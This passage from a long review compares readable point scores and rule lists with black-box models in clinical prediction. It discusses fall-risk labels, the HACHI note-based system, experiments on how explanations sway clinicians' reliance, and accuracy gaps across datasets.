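| Altered awareness of surroundings | 1 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Impulsive | 2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Does not understand own limits | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| One / two / three or more pieces of equipment | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1.8 / 2.7 / 3.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| One fall in the six months before admission | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| One / two or more high-risk drugs | 3 / 5 | 2.0 / 2.4 | 2 / 2 |
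| Sedated procedure in past 24 hours | 7 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Needs assistance to move | 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Unsteady gait | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Poor sight or hearing that affects movement | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |

Suppose a 72-year-old woman needs help to walk, is incontinent, has one drip and takes one high-risk drug. She scores 10 points on the old form, a moderate risk, and 14.2 on the new one, a high risk. The new form keeps the old items and cut-offs, but the decimals make the score harder to add up by hand. A hospital could round them but would then need to test the score again.

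The researchers also built a version with 22 extra variables from the electronic record, such as a separate mobility score and the patient's department. They trained XGBoost on both sets of variables.

| Model | AUROC, 18 items | AUROC, with 22 extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Old points | 0.86 | not applicable |
| New points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

On the same 18 items, new points alone closed more than half of the gap between the old form and XGBoost.

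According to the paper's text, at the cut-off of 6, the version with extra variables wrongly flagged 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the old form, and both caught 95% of high-risk patients. The paper's patient counts show a smaller drop in false alarms, from 44% to 40%, and a rise in sensitivity from 94% to 97%. The two sets of figures differ more at the cut-off of 13, where sensitivity rises from 29% to 34% in the text but from 29% to 56% in the counts.

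### Labels taken from preventive care

Only 498 of the stays, or 0.9%, included a fall. Falls are also a distorted measure of risk because nurses try to prevent them. If two men are equally unsteady and a nurse sets a bed alarm for only one, he may not fall, and his record will then look like a safe patient's. Treatment hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia data in the same way.

Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore based their labels mainly on the preventive measures that patients received. Clinical experts picked out 12 of the 30 standard measures as "targeted", meaning that staff reserve them for patients at high risk. They include bed alarms, more frequent rounds and constant observation. A patient counted as high-risk after receiving at least six targeted measures in every three-day window for at least half of the stay, and as low-risk after receiving no more than one. The researchers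 added 108 patients to the high-risk group because their measures matched those of someone who later fell. This gave 13,945 high-risk and 20,265 low-risk patients. (The abstract appears to swap the two groups.)

The models therefore largely predict nurses' actions, which the old score influenced. Patients with higher scores received more targeted measures, with a correlation of 0.61. Some items also lead almost directly to a measure on the list. For example, incontinent patients may get a toilet schedule, confused patients may get frequent reorientation, and patients who need help walking may get a physiotherapy consultation. This may be why the item for needing assistance rose from 2 points to 6.5.

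The 2025 points suggest how much the label matters. Equipment such as drips and catheters earns up to 3.1 points when the label is preventive care, but none when it is an actual fall. Equipment may therefore be a better guide to how closely nurses watch a patient than to whether the patient will fall. The points for altered awareness also differ, with 4 in one version and 13 in the other.

In the 2025 version, nurses' decisions still shaped the low-risk group, which included only patients who neither fell nor received any targeted measure. The analysis also left out 38,643 of 46,991 patients, whose true risk was unclear. Among the remaining held-out patients, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and the new points put 42 of 88 fallers in the high-risk band, compared with 26 under the old points.

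Both papers probably overstate how well the scores would rank all the patients on a ward, because they exclude the patients in the middle. The 2026 paper left out about 12,900 patients whose care fitted neither label.

Its estimate of the benefit is also doubtful. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues write that the new score could protect 35 more high-risk patients a week, but almost all the patients labelled high-risk got that label because they had already received at least six targeted measures.

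In another test, the researchers raised the minimum number of measures for a high-risk label from four to eight, which shrank the high-risk group from 20,527 patients to 9,507. In their score, no item's share of the total points moved by more than 2.9 percentage points, while in XGBoost, needing assistance accounted for anywhere from 11% to 35% of the Shapley values. The researchers conclude that their score is more robust.

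The test shows that the points are stable, which is useful to anyone who has to explain them, but it doesn't show that XGBoost's predictions were unstable. In XGBoost, the need for assistance became more important as the separate mobility score became less important. These features measure similar things, so the model could switch between them with little effect on its predictions. All five labels also depended on preventive care.

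### How the new points sorted patients who fell

The paper's counts allow a check against actual falls. The table compares the old and new points for the 18 items across all the stays.

| Points | Fallers in the high-risk band | Others in the high-risk band | Share of the band who fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 183 of 498 | 7,115 of 53,709 | 2.5% |
| New | 244 of 498 | 12,429 of 53,709 | 1.9% |

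The new points put 61 more fallers in the high-risk band but also enlarged the band by 5,375 patients. Fallers made up 1.1% of that increase, barely more than the 0.9% among all patients. When patients in the same band count as ties, the AUROC for actual falls is about 0.69 with either set of points.

These figures can't show which score is better, because preventive care stopped some falls. Nurses were using the old score and gave extra protection to patients who scored high on it. That should have made the old score look worse than it was, yet the new score did no better. To find out whether the new points help, a hospital would need to try them on its wards and count falls.

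### How HACHI searches clinical notes

The UCSF team started from written notes, which contain details that a form may leave out. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that works in rounds to build a logistic regression on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a note mentions that the patient has a headache.

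1. A language model reads each patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. A regression finds the phrases most closely linked to the outcome, and the language model turns them into questions.
3. The language model answers each question for every patient. A penalised logistic regression then gives each question a weight.
4. The program takes out one question and looks for phrases that help explain the outcome beyond the remaining questions. The language model proposes replacements, and the program keeps the best one if it raises the AUROC on held-back patients. It then moves on to the next question.
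5. Clinicians and data scientists review the questions, weights and wrong predictions. They change the instructions, the data or the code, and start another round.

Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on HACHI, explain in *More Than "Means to an End"* that clinicians can change the general instructions but can't delete or rewrite a question directly. They think direct editing could allow more precise feedback. But the reviews took less than eight hours in total for each model, according to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026).

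In AgentScore, a related program, fixed code, rather than clinicians, checks the rules. A language model proposes checklist rules, and the code discards those that are redundant or statistically weak. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentScore matched or beat other ways of building readable scores on eight tasks.

### Errors the clinicians caught

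HACHI's first task was to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that doctors could avoid unnecessary CT scans. The team began with 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without one, from emergency departments in Oakland and at Mission Bay in San Francisco, and limited the model to five questions.

| Round | AUROC | Problem the team found | Response |
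|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Questions about a "brain bleed" and about whether the note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score | Removed children with known results; reworded the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to have the direction that the language model expected |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUROC of 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave both sites equal weight |
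| 4 | 0.91 | Sites now at 0.93 and 0.86 | Stopped |

Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from the CT scan, so the model was using the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Half of the children concerned had come from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan results. For others, the notes contained scan results even though the team had kept only notes dated before the scan. Removing these children left 304 with a brain injury and lowered the first model's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88.

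Readability helped here, because a doctor could spot this fault from the words "brain bleed". The timing fault in the Wuhan covid-19 tree, by contrast, did not show in its three blood tests. Nobody could have seen the gap between the two sites in the list of questions either. The team found that gap by testing each site separately, which works just as well on a black box.

The rule about directions would have blocked the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, but it could also block a finding that is surprising and true. The language model supplies the expected direction, so clinicians still have to check it.

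The other task was to predict kidney injury within seven days of general surgery, using ten questions about notes that anaesthetists wrote before the operation. The first model had an AUROC of 0.60. The clinicians noticed that the instructions covered the patient but not the operation, and adding surgical risks raised the AUROC to 0.70. They then asked for more precise definitions, such as a heart rate above 100 instead of a fast heartbeat, and suggested adding medications. The AUROC rose to 0.73.

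A readable model can still contain oddities that nobody remarks on. In the first kidney model, a low haematocrit (a low share of red cells in the blood) reduced the predicted risk, although anaemia usually goes with a higher risk of kidney injury. Feng and colleagues list haematocrit among the new predictors without commenting on its direction, and the issue no longer arose in the next round.

### Comparisons with existing rules and complex models

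For head injuries, HACHI had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 on the same notes for PECARN, the standard rule. A model built from risk factors that a medical search tool suggested had an AUROC of 0.85. HACHI correctly cleared 81% of the children without a brain injury, compared with 56% for PECARN, but it identified fewer of the children with one (91%, compared with 94%).

This comparison puts PECARN at a disadvantage. Its designers built it to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important injury, whereas HACHI's outcome was any diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. PECARN also relies on a doctor's examination, but here a language model reconstructed the findings from notes. The samples were also small. In the preprint, *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), the confidence interval for the share of uninjured children cleared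 is 55% to 88% for HACHI and 0% to 61% for PECARN.

The team's feedback may also have inflated HACHI's results. After each round, the reviewers could see how the model performed on the test patients, and they changed the procedure in response. Later patients, who had operations from April to December 2024, provide a stricter test of the kidney model. Its AUROC on them was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for both the existing Kheterpal score and the list of suggested risk factors. The second-round model had an AUROC of 0.77, so the more precise definitions didn't improve the model's ranking of these patients.

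Even with that AUROC, the model produced many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 92% of kidney injuries in the earlier period, it correctly classified only 31% of the patients who did not develop one.

Feng and colleagues report that more complex, nonlinear models did no better than the simple sum on either task. If those models used the same answers, this is unsurprising for head injuries, because five yes-or-no answers allow only 32 combinations. The main article does not report a harder comparison, against a black-box model that reads the whole note and predicts the outcome directly.

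The outcome is also far more common in both datasets than it would normally be in a hospital. This doesn't distort the AUROC much, but a hospital would have to recalibrate the predicted risks before using them.

### Where the opacity goes

The final head-injury model is easy to read. Loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by about 4.9. Altered mental status roughly doubles the odds, and a normal gait reduces them by a fifth. It is harder to inspect how the language model classified a child as having lost consciousness.

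The first-round instructions published by Feng and colleagues require the language model to give each answer only as a number from 0 to 1, so a reviewer can see the answer next to the note but not which sentence it came from. If the hospital switches to another language model, the answers could change even though the score's weights stay the same.

Omissions from a note cause a subtler problem. The team reworded its questions to be about the patient rather than the doctor's writing habits, but the questions still begin "Does the note mention". If a busy doctor doesn't record how a child walks, the answer to the question about normal gait is no, and the predicted risk goes up even if the child walks normally.

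*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) measured how much missing inputs can affect six existing clinical scores and formulas, using 1,200 artificial emergency cases. A language model extracted the inputs from each note, and ordinary code did the calculation. When the code treated anything missing as normal, it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category.

The remedy was to let the language model answer "unknown" and to make it quote the note for every finding. The code rejected any quotation that did not appear word for word in the note, then worked out which totals were still possible. For example, a patient with chest pain might have 2 points from the other items on the HEART score and no recorded troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be from 2 to 4, and moderate risk starts at 4, so the program prompts for the troponin result. If the other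 items added no points, the total would be at most 2 and the risk would be low whatever the result, so the program would not prompt for it.

This reduced the share of patients placed in too low a risk category to 0.1%, with an average of 0.92 questions per patient. A simulated doctor answered the questions and an AI wrote the notes, so real results would probably be worse. Real notes also leave out more. Among 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the risk category, and only 13% did for the HEART score.

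An auditor can check extracted answers far more easily than the workings of a random forest. With five answers per child, a doctor could compare the language model's answers with a hundred notes in a day or two and count the mistakes. Feng and colleagues mostly rely on earlier studies for evidence that the extraction is accurate, so a hospital would want to run this check on its own notes.

Feng and colleagues suggest that once the questions and weights are final, clinicians could answer the questions themselves while seeing the patient, without the language model. Every step would then be readable. But the weights came from a language model's answers based on notes, and those answers recorded unconsciousness in 39% of the children. If doctors at the bedside say yes less often, the same weights will give different risks. The team plans to test HACHI's models in real clinical settings.

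## Experiments on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions and trust

Supporters of readable models often assume that clinicians who can see the reasons for a prediction will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Falling Rule Lists* (2014), for example, claims that short lists of if-then rules help people know when to trust a model.

Researchers have tested how explanations affect clinicians by measuring their stated trust in a model, their appropriate reliance on it (following good advice and rejecting bad advice), and the quality of their decisions (how often they are right). Decisions can improve even if reliance is no more appropriate than before.

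Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows 90% of its advice, good or bad, is right about 74 patients (72 of the 80 and 2 of the other 20). If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow 95% of both the good and the bad advice, the total rises to 77. The doctor is right more often but rejects less of the bad advice. If the model were right about only 40 patients, the same increase would lower the total from 42 to 41.

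### A price model that people could read

In one of the most carefully controlled tests of readability, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 lay people to estimate apartment prices with help from a linear regression (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018; final version 2021). Some participants could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two variables or eight. Both versions predicted the same prices for all but one of the test apartments, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the researchers presented the model.

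In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who had the eight-variable black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants in every group would have done better on average by copying the model.

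The model was badly wrong about apartments with too many bathrooms. It greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

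weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved halfway to the prediction. The average weight of advice was about the same for the readable two-variable model as for the eight-variable black box. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's errors, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

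The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the weights had distracted participants from the apartments. Half of the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse on the unusual apartments than people who didn't, as before. With the warning, these two groups did about equally well.

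The participants were lay people paid a flat amount regardless of performance, so clinicians might behave differently. But the experiments show that even a simple and fully accurate display of a model's workings can fail to help users catch errors. The display did help the researchers, who could tell from the weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would get wrong. Auditors similarly look for faults before anyone relies on the model, whereas a clinician has to notice a fault while thinking about a patient.

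### Clinicians with a real point score

Few experiments have tested how clinicians use a point score, rule list or additive model. Most experiments study post-hoc explanations, often of images. For example, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 of which used explanations based on images.

One exception concerns strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each participant judged four cases with the Modified Centor Score, which gives points for age, fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. They then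 judged four others with what they believed was an AI that analysed throat photographs.

The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had written by hand. Its supporting information was either its accuracy figures, a chart of how much each sign had contributed to the answer, or similar cases.

| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with chart of signs | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
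| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Strep-free cases identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Strep-free cases sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Stated trust (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Stated understanding (out of 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

The clinicians said they trusted the point score slightly more, but they agreed with the AI far more often. Their greater trust in the score showed in how they managed patients, since they sent fewer strep-free patients for a test. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the score benefited from being familiar and endorsed by medical organisations. The higher trust may therefore have little to do with being able to read the points.

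The accuracy comparison put the score at a disadvantage. The AI's output was "positive" or "negative" and was always right. The score gave a probability, which was 11% to 17% for patients who had strep and 5% to 10% for those who did not. The researchers counted the higher range as a prediction of strep, but a clinician told that a patient has a 15% chance of strep would reasonably answer "no". Clinicians mainly use the score to decide who needs a test, and a 15% risk may well justify one.

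The study also cannot show whether clinicians relied on the AI appropriately, because the AI never made a mistake that they could catch. Agreement with its advice was therefore just another measure of accuracy.

A better experiment would give every clinician the same score but show only half of them how it was calculated, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. For example, half of the nurses might see only a NEWS2 total of 6, while the others also saw the points for breathing, temperature and the other measurements. Some totals would have to be misleading, perhaps because of a faulty oxygen reading. No one appears to have published such an experiment with practising clinicians.

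Tests of how well people understand a model can't replace experiments on clinicians' decisions. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students answered questions about a decision tree and a rule list that predicted diabetes risk. They did at least as well with the tree, although it was much larger. But the students had a background in machine learning, and the test didn't measure whether they would make good decisions with the models.

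### Deliberately biased advice

If explanations are a safety feature, they should also work when the model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether they do in a 2023 *JAMA* study. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

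The clinicians judged two patients without help, six with AI advice and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

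| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy that clinicians achieved without help. Biased advice lowered accuracy far more than standard advice raised it, and heat maps prevented only about a fifth of that loss. If these effects stayed the same size in practice, AI without heat maps would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20% of patients received biased advice. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%.

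The researchers had expected the heat maps to reveal that the models were biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. Highlighting a bone does not show clinicians that the model is using the patient's age to diagnose pneumonia.

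An if-then rule such as "if the patient is 80 or older, predict pneumonia" would make the reliance on age explicit. Clinicians might well have rejected that rule, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment also took place online, so clinicians could not examine the patient again or ask for another test, as they can in a hospital.

### Skin images shown to doctors and the public

Clinicians may use explanations differently from lay people because their medical knowledge should help them judge what they are told. Xu, Hu and colleagues studied 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

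The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Each person was randomly assigned to receive the bare prediction with a confidence level, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Some participants judged each image before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer first.

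AI help raised the lay people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the highest overall gain because the AI was usually right, not because they helped people judge its advice. They made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern of automation bias. From the figures in the table, written explanations would do better than bare predictions only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. (The overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant.)

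The physicians had the harder task of diagnosing 34 skin conditions from images, without the patient's history, by typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Predictions alone raised this accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and written explanations by 17.7, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

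Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as explaining that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) likewise describes trained clinicians as much more resistant to persuasion.

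The conclusion that physicians resisted the AI's wrong answers is too strong. They were wrong almost nine times in ten without help, so many could have switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's without lowering their scores. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians changed their answer to the AI's wrong one.

Their measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, so most such doctors would look deferential. This also weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, whom Xu and colleagues found to be more deferential than the physicians.

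One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could be useful in practice, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a specialist.

The timing of the advice may matter too. Showing physicians the AI's answer first did not change their final accuracy, but when they also had written explanations, it raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which people who made their own estimates first were not misled by seeing the model's weights.

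Specialists have had somewhat better results with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised the doctors' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses.

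In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions but only to 88.5% with the heat maps, and the second increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes this study as one of only eight, or 15.7% of those it covered, with a low risk of bias.

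### Whether explanations describe the model

A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Rudin objects that no post-hoc explanation can be fully faithful. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) add in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that the clinician then has to judge both the prediction and the explanation.

*Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that heat maps are often noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image. One common method tends to highlight a broad area instead of the exact part of a mole that matters. The review concludes that doctors should not treat such maps as proof that a model is reliable.

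The written explanations in the skin study were less directly connected to the model, because GPT-4V wrote them after a separate image classifier had made the prediction. When the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This was a plausible reason to suspect melanoma, but it did not show how the classifier had reached its prediction. The explanations rarely included invented features, but more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay person would struggle to check.

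Even a faithful explanation does not ensure that people will catch a model's errors. The heat maps in Jabbour's study correctly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but clinicians still followed the models' advice. In the apartment experiments, participants saw the model's actual weights, which are necessarily faithful, and many still missed its errors.

An explanation can also accurately show how a model reached an answer without giving a reason to think the answer is good, a distinction Hatherley and colleagues make. For example, a map that highlights part of a breast scan shows a doctor where the model found signs of cancer. If the doctor has already examined that area and disagrees with the model, the map gives little reason to reconsider.

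### The dispute over black boxes in medicine

The experiments support Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations better than they support Rudin's remedy of using readable models, because hardly any experiments gave clinicians a readable model. The only experiment that directly compared readable and hidden versions of the same model tested lay people, and readability did not improve their decisions. Rudin's case for readable models therefore rests more on what auditors can find in them than on evidence that they help clinicians.

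The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in 2019, arguing that what matters to patients is whether a treatment works. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Because less accurate models put patients at risk, London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that offsets the risk. Hatherley and colleagues quote this charge and also cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation before accuracy in health care than in other fields.

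Hatherley and colleagues argue that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice, because a prediction helps a patient only if clinicians use it well. If doctors ignore an accurate black box but act on a slightly less accurate model that they understand, the less accurate model may save more lives. A prediction's dependence on clinicians makes aspirin a poor comparison, since aspirin relieves pain whether or not the doctor understands how it works.

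The benefit of a prediction tool depends partly on whether staff follow its advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* reports a trial in which emergency dispatchers used a machine-learning tool to decide which low-priority patients should get an ambulance first. With the tool, 68.3% of the patients they prioritised had the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), compared with 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28). The researchers estimate that the odds ratio would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the tool. An earlier trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest found no effect, which its researchers blamed on nurses not acting on the alerts.

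Neither trial tested whether more staff would have followed a readable model. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice if they found the algorithm opaque. Clinicians' views are mixed. In *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, clinicians said that knowing how a tool produces its risk scores was critical for trust. Emergency physicians in *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* generally welcomed machine learning despite knowing little about how it worked.

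A short explanation of the general method may be enough to make many doctors comfortable using a model. In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure* tool, only 8% of the emergency physicians surveyed disagreed that they would be comfortable using such a model once they had been taught how it worked. What doctors say about trust may not match their decisions, though, since the strep throat study shows that clinicians can say they trust one tool more while agreeing more often with another.

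A hospital could also combine the two kinds of model. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) proposes giving users readable rules for the patients those rules cover and using a black box for the rest. In its example, two rules cover 70% of cases and reduce accuracy by 0.3%, while a complete rule list reduces it by 2.8%. Clinicians could then read the reason for most predictions with little loss of accuracy, but the black box would probably still handle many of the difficult patients.

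*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that trust in a model should be based not on explanations but on validation and impact studies, which test whether using the model improves decisions. Explanations can mislead because people tend to read them as statements about cause. A doctor who learns that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia might conclude that asthma is protective. Another might dismiss the model as wrong, even though it is accurate for patients who receive intensive care.

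The experiments support much of this argument. Explanations sometimes made people trust or follow a model more without helping them recognise its errors, and none of the clinician studies showed that explanations reliably protect patients from a bad model. But validation can also miss errors, such as the asthma error, and impact studies can miss rare ones. Trials of ward alerts have had mixed results.

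Clinicians can ask about a model's data even if they can't interpret the model. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, such as whether researchers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. None of the seven is about explanations of individual predictions. One is about what the model predicted and how its developers defined the outcome. That question could have led a doctor to the asthma error, because the pneumonia models predicted deaths among patients in hospital, not those at home.

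## How large the accuracy gap is across many datasets, and why

A random forest's AUROC was only 0.004 higher than a flag count's for sepsis patients, while eCART's was about 0.07 higher than that of NEWS on general wards. Single comparisons like these are weak evidence of how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a readable model for another disease. Researchers choose the datasets and the competing models, and they are more likely to publish a comparison that their own model wins. Comparisons across many datasets or methods reduce this bias but don't remove it.

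### The 2019 review and later hospital comparisons

In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies containing 282 comparisons of logistic regression with machine learning in clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias, the two approaches ranked patients equally well on average. Machine learning did clearly better in the other 137, so poor testing probably explains much of its apparent advantage.

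The reviewers averaged the differences on the logit scale, ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), where the same gain in AUROC counts for more near 1 because gains there are harder to achieve. In the comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning led by an average of 0.34 on this scale, enough to raise an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In the comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a margin of error of 0.18. This means that if logistic regression scored 0.75, machine learning could plausibly average anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78.

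The median study in the review had 1,250 patients, which is few for a flexible method. The reviewers also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although a small tree is a threshold-based classifier and usually predicts worse than a forest. Their average therefore probably understates how well forests and boosted trees can predict.

Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, studied when machine learning predicts better than the Cox model, a readable regression for the time until an event such as death. In simulated data with interactions or curved relationships, machine learning predicted better once there were at least 500 patients. On ordinary tables of clinical data, the gains were minimal, and some nearly disappeared when the researchers added a penalty that shrinks the Cox model's weights. This suggests that black boxes sometimes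 predict better only because they are compared with a regression that lacks such a penalty.

Among 35,128 intensive-care patients in MIMIC III, XGBoost had the highest AUROC for predicting death in hospital and stays longer than three and seven days. The explainable boosting machine, whose curves a reader can plot, scored 0.002 to 0.009 lower. The gap in the area under the precision-recall curve was larger, at 0.010 to 0.028, which matters because only about 10% of the patients died.

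Both models used 465 variables, most of them summaries of 11 measurements over different parts of the first day, and nobody could review 465 curves carefully. With only 11 or 14 variables, the explainable boosting machine's AUROC came within 0.001 to 0.010 of XGBoost's. But for predicting death, cutting the variables from 465 to 14 lowered the AUROC of both the black boxes and the additive models by 0.014 to 0.027, so the choice of variables mattered more than whether the model was a black box or readable.

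### Mortality after admission in Singapore

*Survival Modeling Using Deep Learning, Machine Learning, and Statistical Methods* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 124,873 emergency admissions to Singapore General Hospital. The patient died within 90 days in 10.2% of these admissions. The paper reports the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died sooner. It can be interpreted much like an AUROC.

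| Model | Variables | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScore-Survival, a point score | 16 | 0.867 |
| Gradient boosting | 16 | 0.880 |
| Cox regression | 60 | 0.879 |
| Random survival forest | 60 | 0.889 |
| Gradient boosting | 60 | 0.891 |
| DeepSurv, a neural network | 60 | 0.893 |

The point score was 0.026 behind the neural network, a gap too large to be due to chance in a dataset of this size. About half of the gap disappears when the point score, which uses 16 variables, is compared with boosting that also uses 16, and most of the rest comes from the other 44 variables. This split is rough because each method ranked the variables in its own way and may have picked a different 16.

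Wang and colleagues also tried the methods on Asian patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. A seven-variable point score had a C-index of 0.788, and DeepSurv, with 25 variables, had 0.794. Both confidence intervals ran from about 0.7 to 0.9, so we can't tell from this result whether the gap is smaller for these patients. Four of the eight researchers had helped develop AutoScore-Survival, so the team had some interest in a good result for the point score.

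### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

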